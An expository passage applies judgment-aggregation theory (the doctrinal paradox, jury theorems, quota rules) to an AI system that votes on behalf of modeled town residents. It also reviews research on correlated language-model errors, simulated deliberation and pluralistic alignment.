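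Errors that lean in one direction are much more dangerous. The last row of the table assumes that the models drift toward popular opinion, as they did in the tests of individual fidelity. Eight of the 33 residents who doubt safety, and eight of the 32 who doubt the benefit, are modeled as doubting neither. That is 16 wrong answers, fewer than the 20 we would expect from random errors. Yet r now passes with 51 votes, and both procedures turn off the lights. The contradiction between the reasons and the verdict has also disappeared, so the designer could not detect the errors from the tallies.

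A bias toward caution would have the opposite effect. If the models represented 17 residents who expect safe streets as fearful, q would drop to 50 votes and fail.

### When the residents may be wrong

Even with perfect models, the town has to decide how far to trust its residents. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet gave a reason to trust majorities. Suppose an odd number of people judge whether something is true, and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if three judges are each right with probability 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784.

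Bovens and Rabinowicz used the theorem to compare premise-based and conclusion-based voting. In their example, a university department decides whether to give a colleague tenure, which requires both good enough teaching and good enough research. They assume that each voter has the same chance of being right about each premise, and that a voter's errors on the two premises are independent. For three voters with a 0.7 chance of being right about each premise, their formulas give the following chances of a yes.

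| What is true | Premise-based procedure says yes | Conclusion-based procedure says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| Only one premise | 0.169 | 0.114 |
| Neither premise | 0.047 | 0.023 |

When both premises are true, the premise-based procedure reaches the right conclusion only if the majority is right about both, which has probability 0.784², or 0.615. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each judge votes yes with probability 0.7², or 0.49, so a majority of the three votes yes with probability 0.485. When only one premise is true, the premise-based procedure reaches the wrong conclusion if the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which has probability 0.784 × 0.216, or 0.169.

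The premise-based procedure returns yes more often in every row, because whenever a majority accepts both premises, each premise also has a majority. It is therefore more accurate when the right answer is yes and less accurate when it is no. If each premise is true half the time, the two procedures are almost equally accurate overall, at 80.7% for premise-based and 80.9% for conclusion-based. If each premise is true 60% of the time, the premise-based procedure is more accurate, at 77.3% compared with 75.6%.

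These percentages give equal weight to both mistakes. If wrongly darkening dangerous streets is worse than wrongly lighting safe ones, a panel of three has more reason to vote on the verdict. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) addresses the same problem using ROC analysis, a standard way of weighing correct acceptances against false ones.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also ask how often a group is right for the right reasons. Suppose dark streets would be dangerous but the benefit is real. A town that thinks dark streets are safe and denies the benefit is correct to keep the lights on, but only by luck. The premise-based procedure is always better at avoiding such luck. In the three-judge example, it gets both premises right with probability 0.615, while a majority of the judges is right about both with probability 0.485. This supports Pettit's demand that groups stand by their reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz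 add that someone who cares only about reliable decisions may prefer the conclusion-based procedure for small groups of less competent voters, when the premises are seldom both true.

The case for voting on the premises rather than the verdict is stronger in larger groups. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated that if each person is right on each premise with probability 0.7 and both premises are true, only 49% of people can be expected to accept both, so a majority vote on the verdict becomes more likely to fail as the group grows. Its chance of being right is about 0.42 with 101 people, 0.26 with 1,001 and 0.02 with 10,001, while the premise-based procedure becomes practically certain to be right. For the verdict vote to succeed in large groups, each person must be right on each premise with probability above √0.5, or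 about 0.707. The threshold rises to 0.794 with three premises and 0.933 with ten. If at least one premise is false, both procedures become almost certain to be right as the group grows, and the verdict vote gets there faster.

List's results also help interpret a contradiction between the tallies. When competence is between 0.5 and 0.707, a large group's tallies almost always contradict each other if both premises are true, and almost never do if one is false. Under these assumptions, a profile like the town's would be good evidence that the lights should go off.

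But the town's profile doesn't fit the assumptions. If residents judged the two premises independently, we would expect about 46 to accept both and 11 to reject both, but 35 accept both and none reject both. The jury theorem can still apply to each premise separately, since it requires independence between people, not between premises. For p, there must also be a right answer.

The models' misstatements add to the residents' own errors. Suppose each real resident is right on each premise with probability 0.75, and each model misstates its resident with probability 0.1. A modeled judgment is then right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. The chance of being right on both premises is about 0.56 (0.75²) for a real resident and 0.49 (0.70²) for a modeled one. When both premises are true, a large real electorate would therefore get the verdict right, while its modeled counterpart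 would get it wrong. Votes on the separate premises would be right in both cases.

Taking the majority judgment doesn't help if people are usually wrong. If each of 101 residents independently had a 45% chance of being right about safety, the majority would be right only about 16% of the time, and adding residents would lower that chance further. In *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) argues that without evidence of competence, we should expect the theorem's favorable conclusion about majorities to fail. He proposes giving extra weight to people who show more signs of rational judgment, and guaranteeing everyone a minimum weight of one.

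### When the models share their errors

The jury theorem also needs people to make their mistakes independently, and models of people may not. If the error rate is still 10% but a bias in the underlying language model causes all the errors, then on each premise there is a 90% chance that every model is right and a 10% chance that every model reports the opposite of what its resident thinks. The expected support is still 64.4 for p, 63.6 for q and 34.2 for r, but p now gets either 68 votes or 32, and q gets either 67 or 33. The premise-based procedure turns off the lights only if neither premise is reversed, so it departs from the residents' real premise votes 19% of the time, compared with almost never when errors are independent. The verdict vote keeps the lights on every time, because r never has more than 35 supporters.

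Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far different language models share their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli put this into a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of independent votes,

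n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. For the nine models this gives 2.18. However many judges we add, the number cannot exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

Voting by the nine-model panel barely improved accuracy, from 71.8% for the best single model to 72.0%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, so treating unanimity among models as decisive is risky. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Giving more weight to the more accurate models also made little difference, so weights like Romaniega Sancho's may not solve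 this problem.

If the same correlation held among 100 modeled residents, the formula would give 2.5 effective votes. A correlation of 0.1 would give about 9, and one of 0.01 about 50. However, Kohli's models answered for themselves rather than as particular people. Using different information about each resident may make the models' errors less correlated. But all 100 would run on the same language model, and the evidence that personal models drift toward generic answers suggests that many of their errors would be in the same direction. Real residents share errors too, for instance if they all read the same alarming story about crime. In Kohli's data, human annotators supplied roughly twice as many effective votes as the models, but were still far from fully independent.

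The effect on the two voting procedures depends on how the errors are shared. Suppose that, on each premise, there is a 40% chance that a common influence gives all the modeled residents the same answer, and that otherwise they answer independently. Each resident is still right with probability 0.7, and the correlation between their errors is 0.4, close to Kohli's figure. With 101 modeled residents, the chances of a yes are as follows.

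| What is true | Errors | Premise-based procedure | Conclusion-based procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises | independent | above 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Both premises | partly shared | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Only one premise | independent | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Only one premise | partly shared | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Shared errors take away much of the premise-based procedure's advantage in large groups. The majority on each premise is now right 88% of the time, about as often as a majority of seven independent judges would be, and adding more modeled residents cannot raise this figure. The verdict vote does better than before when both premises are true, because if a common influence leads everyone to the right answer on one premise, support for r rises to about 70%, the same as support for the other premise. Kohli's results suggest that even this example may be too optimistic, since voting raised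 accuracy only from the models' average of about 67.5% to 72.0%.

The system cannot detect a shared error from its own tallies, because models that make the same error agree with one another. It needs outside evidence. Accident records could provide this for q, but to learn what the residents think, the system has to ask some of them. Peng and colleagues estimate that their models' average answer predicted the human average about as accurately as a poll of ten people. A random sample of 30 residents would estimate support for p with a standard error of less than nine percentage points, and comparing those residents' answers with their models' answers would show whether the models tend to err in one direction.

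## Limiting how the modeled people may disagree

The impossibility theorems assume universal domain, which requires the aggregation rule to work for every profile people could submit. A designer could drop that requirement and keep majority voting on every proposition, hoping that the profiles for which it fails won't occur. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how people's views on the different questions are related.

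### When disagreement runs along one line

List calls a profile unidimensionally aligned if we can line people up from left to right so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. The line might run from trusting to cautious, or from urban to rural, but the condition doesn't require the order to have any such meaning.

The town would have an aligned profile if the 32 residents who doubt the benefit also doubted that the streets would stay safe.

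| Modeled residents, left to right | p: worthwhile benefit | q: streets stay safe | r: lights off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | yes | yes | yes |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
| 32 | no | no | no |
| **Yes answers** | **68** | **35** | **35** |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **no** | **no** |

The majority judgments are now consistent, and they match those of the group in the middle. This always happens. In a line of 101 people, for example, the 51st has 50 on each side, and the people who accept a proposition form an unbroken block that starts at one end. The block includes the 51st person exactly when it contains a majority. The majority therefore accepts exactly what the middle person accepts, and its judgments are consistent because that person's are. With 100 people, a majority accepts whatever the 50th and 51st both accept, and the vote is tied wherever those two disagree.

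The real street-lights profile cannot be aligned. The 35 are the only residents who accept r, so they would have to stand at one end of the line. The 33 are the only ones who reject q, and the 32 are the only ones who reject p, so each of these groups would also have to stand at an end, but a line has only two ends.

*Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2010) gives a more general condition, value-restriction, adapted from the economist Amartya Sen's work on rankings. A profile is value-restricted if every minimally inconsistent set contains two propositions that nobody accepts together. Majorities then cannot accept the whole set, because any two majorities share at least one person, who would have to accept both propositions.

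Some value-restricted profiles are not aligned. If a town votes on street lights and library hours, and people hold all four combinations of answers, they can't be ordered on a line as alignment requires. Majority voting still gives consistent results because neither answer constrains the other. On the street-lights agenda, however, value restriction and alignment are equivalent. Both require that nobody accepts both premises, nobody accepts only p, or nobody accepts only q.

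This is much more than consistency requires. The contradiction also disappears once r has a majority, even if all three groups still have members. As List notes, majority judgments are consistent exactly when every minimally inconsistent set contains some proposition without a majority. A system can check this only once it has everyone's answers.

A system that runs unattended also needs a plan for profiles that fail the check. It could accept the majority judgments when they are consistent and otherwise derive the verdict from the premises. In the town, leaving ties aside, this is the premise-based procedure, because that procedure gives the same result as majority voting whenever the majorities are consistent. So limiting the domain doesn't give the designer a new rule here, but it matters because the choice between the existing rules is less important if the conflict is rare.

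### How often majorities conflict

List calculated the probability of a conflict under the town's linking rule. He assumed that each person's judgment set is drawn independently from the same probability distribution over the four consistent sets.

| Chance of accepting both premises / only p / only q / neither | 3 people | 31 people | 101 people | 1,001 people | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
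| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 24% / 27% / 25% / 24% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 0.22 | 0.91 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 1 |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.16 | below 0.01 | 0 |

When the four judgment sets are equally likely, each premise wins a majority half the time, so both win a quarter of the time. A large group almost always rejects r, since only about 25% of its members accept it, so the limit is 0.25. But a tiny change in the probabilities can move the limit to 1 or 0. In the second row, each premise has 51% support, and a large enough group will almost certainly accept both and reject r. In the third row, q has 49% support, so a large enough group will almost certainly reject it and avoid the conflict.

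The street-lights town resembles the fourth row. If we drew three people at random from a large population with the same group shares as the town, they would conflict about 22% of the time (6 × 0.35 × 0.33 × 0.32), because a conflict among three people needs one from each group. With 101 people, the probability is above 99%. Modeling more residents is easy for an AI system, but here it would only make a conflict more likely.

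List also compared these results with research on Condorcet's cycles, which become rarer in large electorates under plausible assumptions about people's preferences. He suggests that conflicts between reasons and verdicts are more likely than cycles. Asking for rankings rules out even the veto rule, but majority voting may have fewer problems with rankings in practice.

Real residents don't all have the same probabilities, and their views may be related. *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes* (Liu and Xia, 2022) allows for this with an adversary who assigns each person a probability distribution from a fixed set to make a conflict as likely as possible. The adversary can make people's underlying views as similar or as different as it likes, but the random variation around those views is independent from person to person. Everyone must also have at least some small chance of holding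 each judgment set, which would be true of models that make random errors on both premises.

Liu and Xia prove that the adversary's best result follows one of four patterns as the number of people, n, grows. This holds for any number of premises, any linking rule and any voting thresholds.

| Highest probability of a conflict | When this happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No profile of this size produces a conflict | One person |
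| Shrinks exponentially | Every mix of the allowed distributions gives consistent collective judgments, however any ties fall | Each person has a 64–70% chance of accepting both premises |
| Shrinks in proportion to 1/√n | A conflict is possible, but the verdict depends on one premise and has a matching threshold | r only repeats p, and a tie counts as yes on p but no on r |
| Stays above some positive number | All other cases | Each person is equally likely to hold any of the four sets, or has a 32% chance of each of the town's three sets and 4% of the fourth |

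In the last example, the probability stays above a positive number even if the adversary tries to prevent conflicts. Simulations with a million trials for each assignment of distributions agreed with the theorem.

Neither analysis estimates how often the conflict occurs in real groups. Liu and Xia point out that data are scarce, because courts and similar bodies decide few cases and often keep their members' judgments private. The results do show that the conflict is rare in a large town only if most people accept the verdict or some premise clearly lacks a majority, so a designer cannot dismiss it.

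### Whether discussion can bring people into line

People whose views are not aligned might become aligned by talking. List mentions this possibility, citing theoretical work on deliberative democracy rather than measurements. The idea is appealing because people can become aligned without agreeing about the decision.

Suppose the residents learn in a discussion that the electricity savings are so large that only accidents could outweigh them. Anyone who expects safe streets must then accept that there is a benefit, so nobody can accept only q. Residents could still disagree about how many accidents to expect. Those who expect few would accept both premises, those who expect a moderate number would accept only the benefit, and those who expect many would accept neither. These three positions form the aligned profile described above.

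Alignment guarantees a consistent result, but the verdict would depend on what the 32 people who had accepted only q came to believe. If they all accepted the benefit, r would pass with 67 votes, but if they all expected many accidents, r would stay at 35.

Experiments with people show that discussion changes judgments. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reviews studies in which small groups agreed on answers to factual questions, such as how many countries lie in the Southern Hemisphere. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of a large crowd's independent answers. Other studies found that social influence led to herding and made people less accurate.

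Discussion also affects moral judgments. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people became more willing to harm one person to help many when they decided as a group. A recent study attributed this entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences and found no decrease in people's concern for moral rules.

These experiments measured accuracy and moral choices, not alignment, and a shift in a common direction doesn't necessarily remove a conflict. If a discussion persuaded three of the 33 residents and three of the 32 to accept both premises, r would have 41 votes, p 71 and q 70, so the majorities would still contradict each other.

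### Discussion among language models

An AI system could hold the discussion among its modeled residents instead. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for simulating such discussions. Each agent is a language model that can play a respondent drawn from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The designer chooses which agents see which answers. In an "ensemble", the agents work separately. In a "chain", each agent builds on earlier answers, and in a "debate", two agents take turns. In a "graph", the designer draws the connections and can give one agent influence over many others. A moderator can then summarize the answers.

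The library produced useful text in three small experiments. In 88% of trials, conservatives preferred solar-panel ideas based on a simulated focus group of conservatives over ideas from a single prompt. When simulated liberals had critiqued a text, liberals preferred it in 69% of trials for charter-school descriptions and 66% for homeless-shelter proposals. But these experiments tested whether the output appealed to a type of person, not whether an agent's stated views changed as a particular person's would. In the solar-panel experiment, the simulated conservatives did not even see one another's answers.

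When agents talk to each other, they tend to converge, and they leave out much of what they know. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked this in 710 ethical disputes and 1,044 news stories. They split the background of each case into separate facts and marked those that could change someone's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial yes-or-no position, and the agents talked for three rounds.

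By the last round, between 22% and about 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's answer. GPT-4.1 lost more than half in every setting, while Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost between 22% and 38%. Some loss is natural because summaries leave things out, but on the news stories GPT-4.1 lost 68% when the agents all read one another's answers and only 19% when they wrote three rounds without interacting. Individual agents retained even less by the study's measure, but that measure also falls when an agent picks up new facts from others, so it exaggerates the problem.

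The agents' positions also converged, often on the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. The final majority matched that answer in 59% to 76% of cases. About 50% would match by chance if yes and no were equally common, so the tendency is noticeable but far from complete. Instructing the agents to be stubborn kept their positions more varied but did little to preserve the facts. Mixing GPT, Gemini and Qwen agents helped more. Those groups kept 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for groups of different GPT versions.

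Discussion can change the agents' views even when they all have the same information. Keshmirian and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model, which talked for six rounds. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, discussion raised the odds of a more approving rating by about 80%. It had no significant effect when the harm was less direct, such as harm caused by flipping a switch.

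All six models shifted in the same direction, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. On a separate scale, five of the six became more willing to accept harm to some people in order to help others, whereas the human shift came from greater attention to consequences. The copies all received the same dilemma and did not represent any person's values. So if a modeled resident stops objecting to a risk that falls on a few night walkers, the change may come from the discussion format rather than from anything that would persuade the real resident.

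The strongest evidence for simulated discussion comes from Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues. They put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room, where the models exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated 100 scientific papers, looked for sabotage in 50 records of AI agents at work, and forecast 44 results at the 2026 World Cup. In all four tasks, the group's agreed answer was more accurate on average than the mean of the three models' initial answers. On the World Cup, the groups did about as well as a betting market.

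These gains required different models. When groups of three copies of one model discussed the jars and a sample of the papers, their answers did not significantly improve on the average of the copies' initial answers. This is a problem for a town whose 100 modeled residents all run on the same language model. Information about different residents might supply some of the missing variety, but the experiment didn't test that. All four tasks also had an answer to score against, so the results are more relevant to predicting whether the streets would stay safe than to judging whether a benefit is worthwhile.

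Discussion also left little disagreement. When the models rated the sabotage records again in private, 417 of 447 ratings exactly matched the group's answer, although the instructions allowed any rating. The new ratings were more accurate, and such agreement is harmless if the models are only trying to find the right answer. But it can be a problem when a model is supposed to report what a particular resident thinks.

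### Agreement that no resident reached

Suppose the lighting system holds a simulated discussion, and all 32 modeled residents who accepted only q come to see a benefit. The lights go off with 67 votes. If the same 32 had instead come to doubt the safety of the streets, the lights would have stayed on, with 65 votes against switching them off. Both results are consistent, and an official who saw only the final tally would have no reason to question it. But the real residents have heard none of the arguments and are still divided into groups of 35, 33 and 32, so the system has removed the contradiction only from its own records.

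The designer's choice of underlying model, order of speakers or instructions may have strongly influenced the result. Even one line of instructions can matter. Ashkinaze and colleagues told some agents to give more weight to rational arguments and others to value emotional ones, and readers could tell which was which 89% of the time.

A designer can also create alignment by accident, without any discussion. Suppose the system gives each resident a single score for comfort with change, and predicts that people above 3 will see a benefit and people above 6 will expect safe streets. Every profile will then be aligned, because the scores put the residents in order. Anyone above 6 is also above 3, so the model can't represent the 32 residents who accept only q. Majority voting will always give this system consistent answers, but only because the system misdescribes a third of the town.

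A simulated discussion is easier to defend as a forecast of what residents would think after a real one. The system should then report two tallies, one of present views and one of predicted views. It could test the forecast by inviting some residents to a real discussion and comparing how their views change with how their models' views changed. The 32 who accept only q would be especially informative, since the verdict depends on their views after discussion. If most of them kept their views, the original conflict would remain and the town would need another way to settle it.

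Even an accurate forecast that people would be persuaded doesn't persuade them. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation lacks a key benefit of human deliberation, its effect on the participants, and they say they do not aim to replace people. A resident who still sees no benefit could reasonably object if the lights went off because her model's output had changed.

The system could instead use the simulation to look for information that might change people's minds, such as how the electricity savings compare with the cost of accidents, and then give it to the residents themselves. It should take this information from the agents' opening answers as well as their final ones. Wan and colleagues found that nearly all the facts were present before discussion began, and that specific details were more likely to disappear than general statements.

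## Settling fewer questions

If the residents still disagree after a discussion, the town can avoid contradicting itself by answering fewer questions. Collective rationality requires a judgment on every proposition, and majority voting can produce contradictions partly because it meets that requirement. The lighting system could instead accept a proposition only when a very large majority supports it, and otherwise leave it undecided.

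### How large a majority is enough

If the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has k members, the group's judgments are always consistent as long as every proposition needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes to be accepted.

List explains why. Suppose the group accepted all k propositions in the set. Fewer than 1/k of the people would reject each one, so even if nobody rejected more than one, those who rejected any would be fewer than the whole group. At least one person would therefore accept all k, which is impossible because everyone is consistent. The argument also covers smaller sets, which need a lower threshold.

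In the street-lights case, the largest such set is {p, q, not-r}, so k is 3 and a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes, or at least 67 out of 100. The benefit premise passes with 68 votes and the safety premise with 67. Neither r, with 35 votes, nor its rejection, with 65, reaches the threshold, so the system accepts both premises but reaches no verdict on r.

If the residents also vote on the linking rule, then the rule, p, q and not-r form a minimally inconsistent set of four. The threshold rises to more than three quarters, or 76 votes, and only the linking rule passes. More premises raise the threshold further. With ten conditions for switching off and an agreed linking rule, k is 11 and a proposition needs 91 votes.

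List describes the drawback as a risk of stalemate, since a small minority can block any judgment. In the town, 34 residents could do so. Errors in the models make stalemate more likely. With the 10% random errors considered earlier, expected support for each premise falls below 67, so the system would probably reach no judgment on either.

The thresholds don't have to be equal. Dietrich and List prove in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (2007) that the judgments are always consistent exactly when, for every minimally inconsistent set, the thresholds for its propositions add up to more than k − 1 times the number of people, where k is now the size of that set. For {p, q, not-r}, they must add up to more than 200. Three thresholds of 67 add up to 201, and so do 75 for p, 75 for q and 51 for not-r.

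This second arrangement suits a system that has to act. An ordinary majority of 51 decides r either way, so only a tie leaves the verdict open. In the street-lights case, the lights stay on with 65 votes, and the system takes no view on the benefit or on safety. The rule amounts to the conclusion-based procedure, except that the system also endorses a premise when at least 75 residents accept it.

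### Accepting what follows

Both arrangements can have odd results. With a threshold of 67, the town accepts p and q but not r, although everyone agrees that r follows from them. With the unequal thresholds, 60 votes for r would turn off the lights even if only those 60 people saw a benefit and the town therefore did not accept that there was one.

We could rule this out by requiring deductive closure, which means the group must accept every proposition on the agenda that follows from those it already accepts. But this takes away most of the freedom the group gained by leaving questions open. Suppose every proposition needs m votes out of 100. Two premises with m supporters each may have only 2m − 100 supporters in common, and only those people accept r. For r to pass whenever both premises do, 2m − 100 must be at least m, so m must be 100. The group can then accept only what everyone accepts,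 which in the street-lights case is none of p, q, r or their negations.

This is an example of an oligarchy. An oligarchic rule fixes a set of people in advance, and the group accepts exactly what all of them accept. The rule is a dictatorship if the set has one member and unanimity if it contains the whole town. List credits Gärdenfors with showing, for one class of agendas, that only oligarchies remain possible when closure is required instead of completeness. Dietrich and List, and separately Dokow and Holzman, extended the result. The extended result covers the agenda on which the residents also judge the linking rule, provided that the aggregation rule satisfies universal domain, independence and unanimity preservation and produces consistent judgments.

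Suppose there are two oligarchs, one from the 35 residents who accept both premises and one from the 33 who accept only p. The group then accepts p and the linking rule and leaves q and r open. If one of the 32 who accept only q joins them, the group accepts only the linking rule. Each oligarch can block any judgment but cannot impose one alone. The proof follows the same steps as the dictatorship proof until it reaches a smallest winning coalition. The dictatorship proof then uses completeness to reduce that coalition to one person. Without completeness, the coalition can have several members.

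When everyone must accept the linking rule, Dietrich and List's conditions allow one more family of rules. In this family, the propositions p, q and r each need all 100 votes, but their negations can share any threshold. A threshold of one vote gives the veto rule. If the threshold is 51, the town accepts only not-r, so the lights stay on.

| Votes needed | What the town accepts | Lights | Always accepts what follows? |
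|---|---|---|---|
| 67 for everything | p, q | no verdict | no |
| 75 for p and q, 51 for the rest | not-r | on | no |
| 100 for everything | nothing | no verdict | yes |
| 100 for p, q and r, 51 for their negations | not-r | on | yes |

The last rule would let a single resident out of 100 stop the town from ever deciding to switch off, though it looks attractive in this case. The system could also keep the threshold of 67 for the premises and derive r from them, which is the premise-based procedure with a higher threshold.

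### Three forms of pluralism

Much of the work on pluralistic alignment leaves questions open in a different way, by describing the disagreement instead of resolving it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out a roadmap for the field with three forms of pluralism:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
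- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whichever perspective it is given, such as a culture, a philosophy or a particular value.
- A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is.

If asked whether the lights should go off, an Overton-pluralistic system would explain all three groups' positions. A steerable system could answer as the 33 who fear for safety would. A distributional system would say yes 35% of the time and no 65% of the time.

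None of these answers contradicts itself, because none combines the residents' views into one. A distributional system always gives consistent answers if it picks a resident at random and reports all of that resident's answers. But if it samples each question separately, using the town's totals for p, q and r, it breaks the linking rule about 49% of the time. With either method, if the system acts on what it samples, the decision about the street lights is left to chance. Sorensen and colleagues intend this form mainly for simulating or studying populations, and warn against such randomness where a model's behavior needs tight control.

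Researchers have since built systems and tests for all three forms. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and the people whose views the model should reflect. They counted 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and only 4 for Overton, counting a work more than once if it tested several combinations.

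In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 people in the United States about 60 contested questions. Each participant wrote an opinion, rated how well the answers of eight language models represented it, and voted on other people's opinions. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. On average, the models covered about 39% of the viewpoints. The best answers from all eight models together covered only 69%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the method has a lasting advantage for a system like the town's, because the people themselves judge whether an answer represents them.

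Training can widen the range of perspectives a model covers. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for matching more of the perspectives on a reference list and for not repeating themselves. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 46.7 on their coverage test after training, compared with 27.2 when it was only prompted for several perspectives. But language models wrote many of the reference perspectives, so a high score is weaker evidence that real people would feel represented.

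Other systems create a panel for each case. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) had a model invent six personas to fit each health dilemma, each with its own values and role. A main model then summarized their views, chose the most relevant one, or averaged their predictions, depending on the form of pluralism. With one version of Qwen, this raised the share of relevant values covered from 32% to 44%. But Gemma-7B and ChatGPT covered more values without the personas than with them.

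A long list of topics can still cover a narrow range of opinion. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 with personas covered 98% of the topics that people raised in reviews, but every model tested covered considerably fewer of the perspectives people took on those topics. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models also cover fewer views once a user reveals their own belief. A town official who mentions wanting the lights off may therefore get a shorter list of objections.

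### A simulated ethics committee

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, a system that shows how people with different moral views might argue about a decision. The system, developed at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, has a language model play several personas, such as a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results. The personas make opening statements, reply to one another and vote in a secret ballot. ADEPT records every prompt, speech and vote for people to inspect.

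Zohny's test case was a hospital system that expects 58 patients and has 32 ventilators. Six personas debated four rules for allocating the ventilators and voted for one. Zohny then replaced two of the personas, a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, with a Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser, and ran the debate again. Both panels voted four to two for the same rule, which ranks patients by their chance of survival, breaks ties by a weighted lottery and doesn't take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

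The rule's supporters changed considerably between the two panels, which a report of only the winning option would not have shown. Of the four personas who sat on both panels, only the disability-rights advocate voted for the rule both times. The nurse and the consequentialist switched to it after the legal adviser joined, while the virtue ethicist left it for a stricter rule. But each panel debated only once, and the model's settings allowed some randomness, so part of the change may be due to chance.

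ADEPT produces a winner, but Zohny treats the record of the debate as the main result. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, he calls the system a laboratory rather than an oracle and presents its output as a map of a disagreement. The record needs checking because some personas cited studies inaccurately, and the consequentialist put numbers on lost public trust without explaining their source. The personas also represent moral theories and roles, not particular people. A similar record for the town would show all three groups of residents and their reasons, as well as the tallies.

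### Can one policy satisfy everyone?

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, give a more general reason to stop looking for a single answer. In their model, each group judges every action in a given situation to be either acceptable or unacceptable. A policy, which may choose among actions at random, is universally aligned if every group accepts every action it might take. They argue that no policy can achieve this under three assumptions:

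1. Each group's moral judgments are internally consistent.
2. In some situation, one group accepts an action that another rejects.
3. The policy cannot satisfy everyone just by refusing to act.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions as stated. The town's three groups disagree about switching off the lights, which satisfies the second assumption. But they might all accept the compromise that left every group better off in the bargaining example, which was to dim the lights and pay for a night patrol with the savings. A policy that always chose this compromise would be universally aligned without refusing to act.

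The argument depends on the stronger assumption that in some situation no available action is acceptable to every group. The impossibility then follows immediately, because some group will reject whatever the policy does. This surely happens sometimes. If the town can only leave the lights fully on or turn them off, and some residents find the first unacceptable while others find the second unacceptable, no policy satisfies everyone. But whether it happens in a given case depends on the options, and a designer has to look for compromises before concluding that there are none.

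The formal version of the first assumption requires only that each group give every action a yes or a no. But if a group's members disagree, its judgments have to come from theirs, and the impossibility theorems apply inside the group. The town is such a group, and its majority judgments are inconsistent.

Habib and colleagues also argue that a policy meant to serve every group can fail all of them. Suppose each of N groups accepts only its own favorite action, and the policy chooses each of these actions with probability 1/N. Every group then risks getting an action it rejects. They attribute this policy to the pursuit of fairness or total welfare. But always choosing the same group's favorite satisfies just as many groups on average, so the random choice is needed only to treat the groups equally.

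A milder version allows degrees of acceptance. Each group gives its favorite action a score of 1 and every other action a low score ε, and is satisfied if the expected score reaches a threshold τ. Under the equal lottery, the expected score is ε + (1 − ε)/N, so every group is dissatisfied once N exceeds (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). If ε is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, this happens with three or more groups. This is a good argument against averaging when people feel strongly and agree on little, though it still assumes that no action scores well with more than one group.

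The proposals in *Mission Impossible* are sounder than its proof. Habib and colleagues recommend asking people which actions they find acceptable instead of having them choose between two actions at a time. If all 100 modeled residents would tolerate dimmed lights but each ranks either "on" or "off" first, a list of acceptable options would reveal the agreement that a count of first choices misses.

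### When the system has to act

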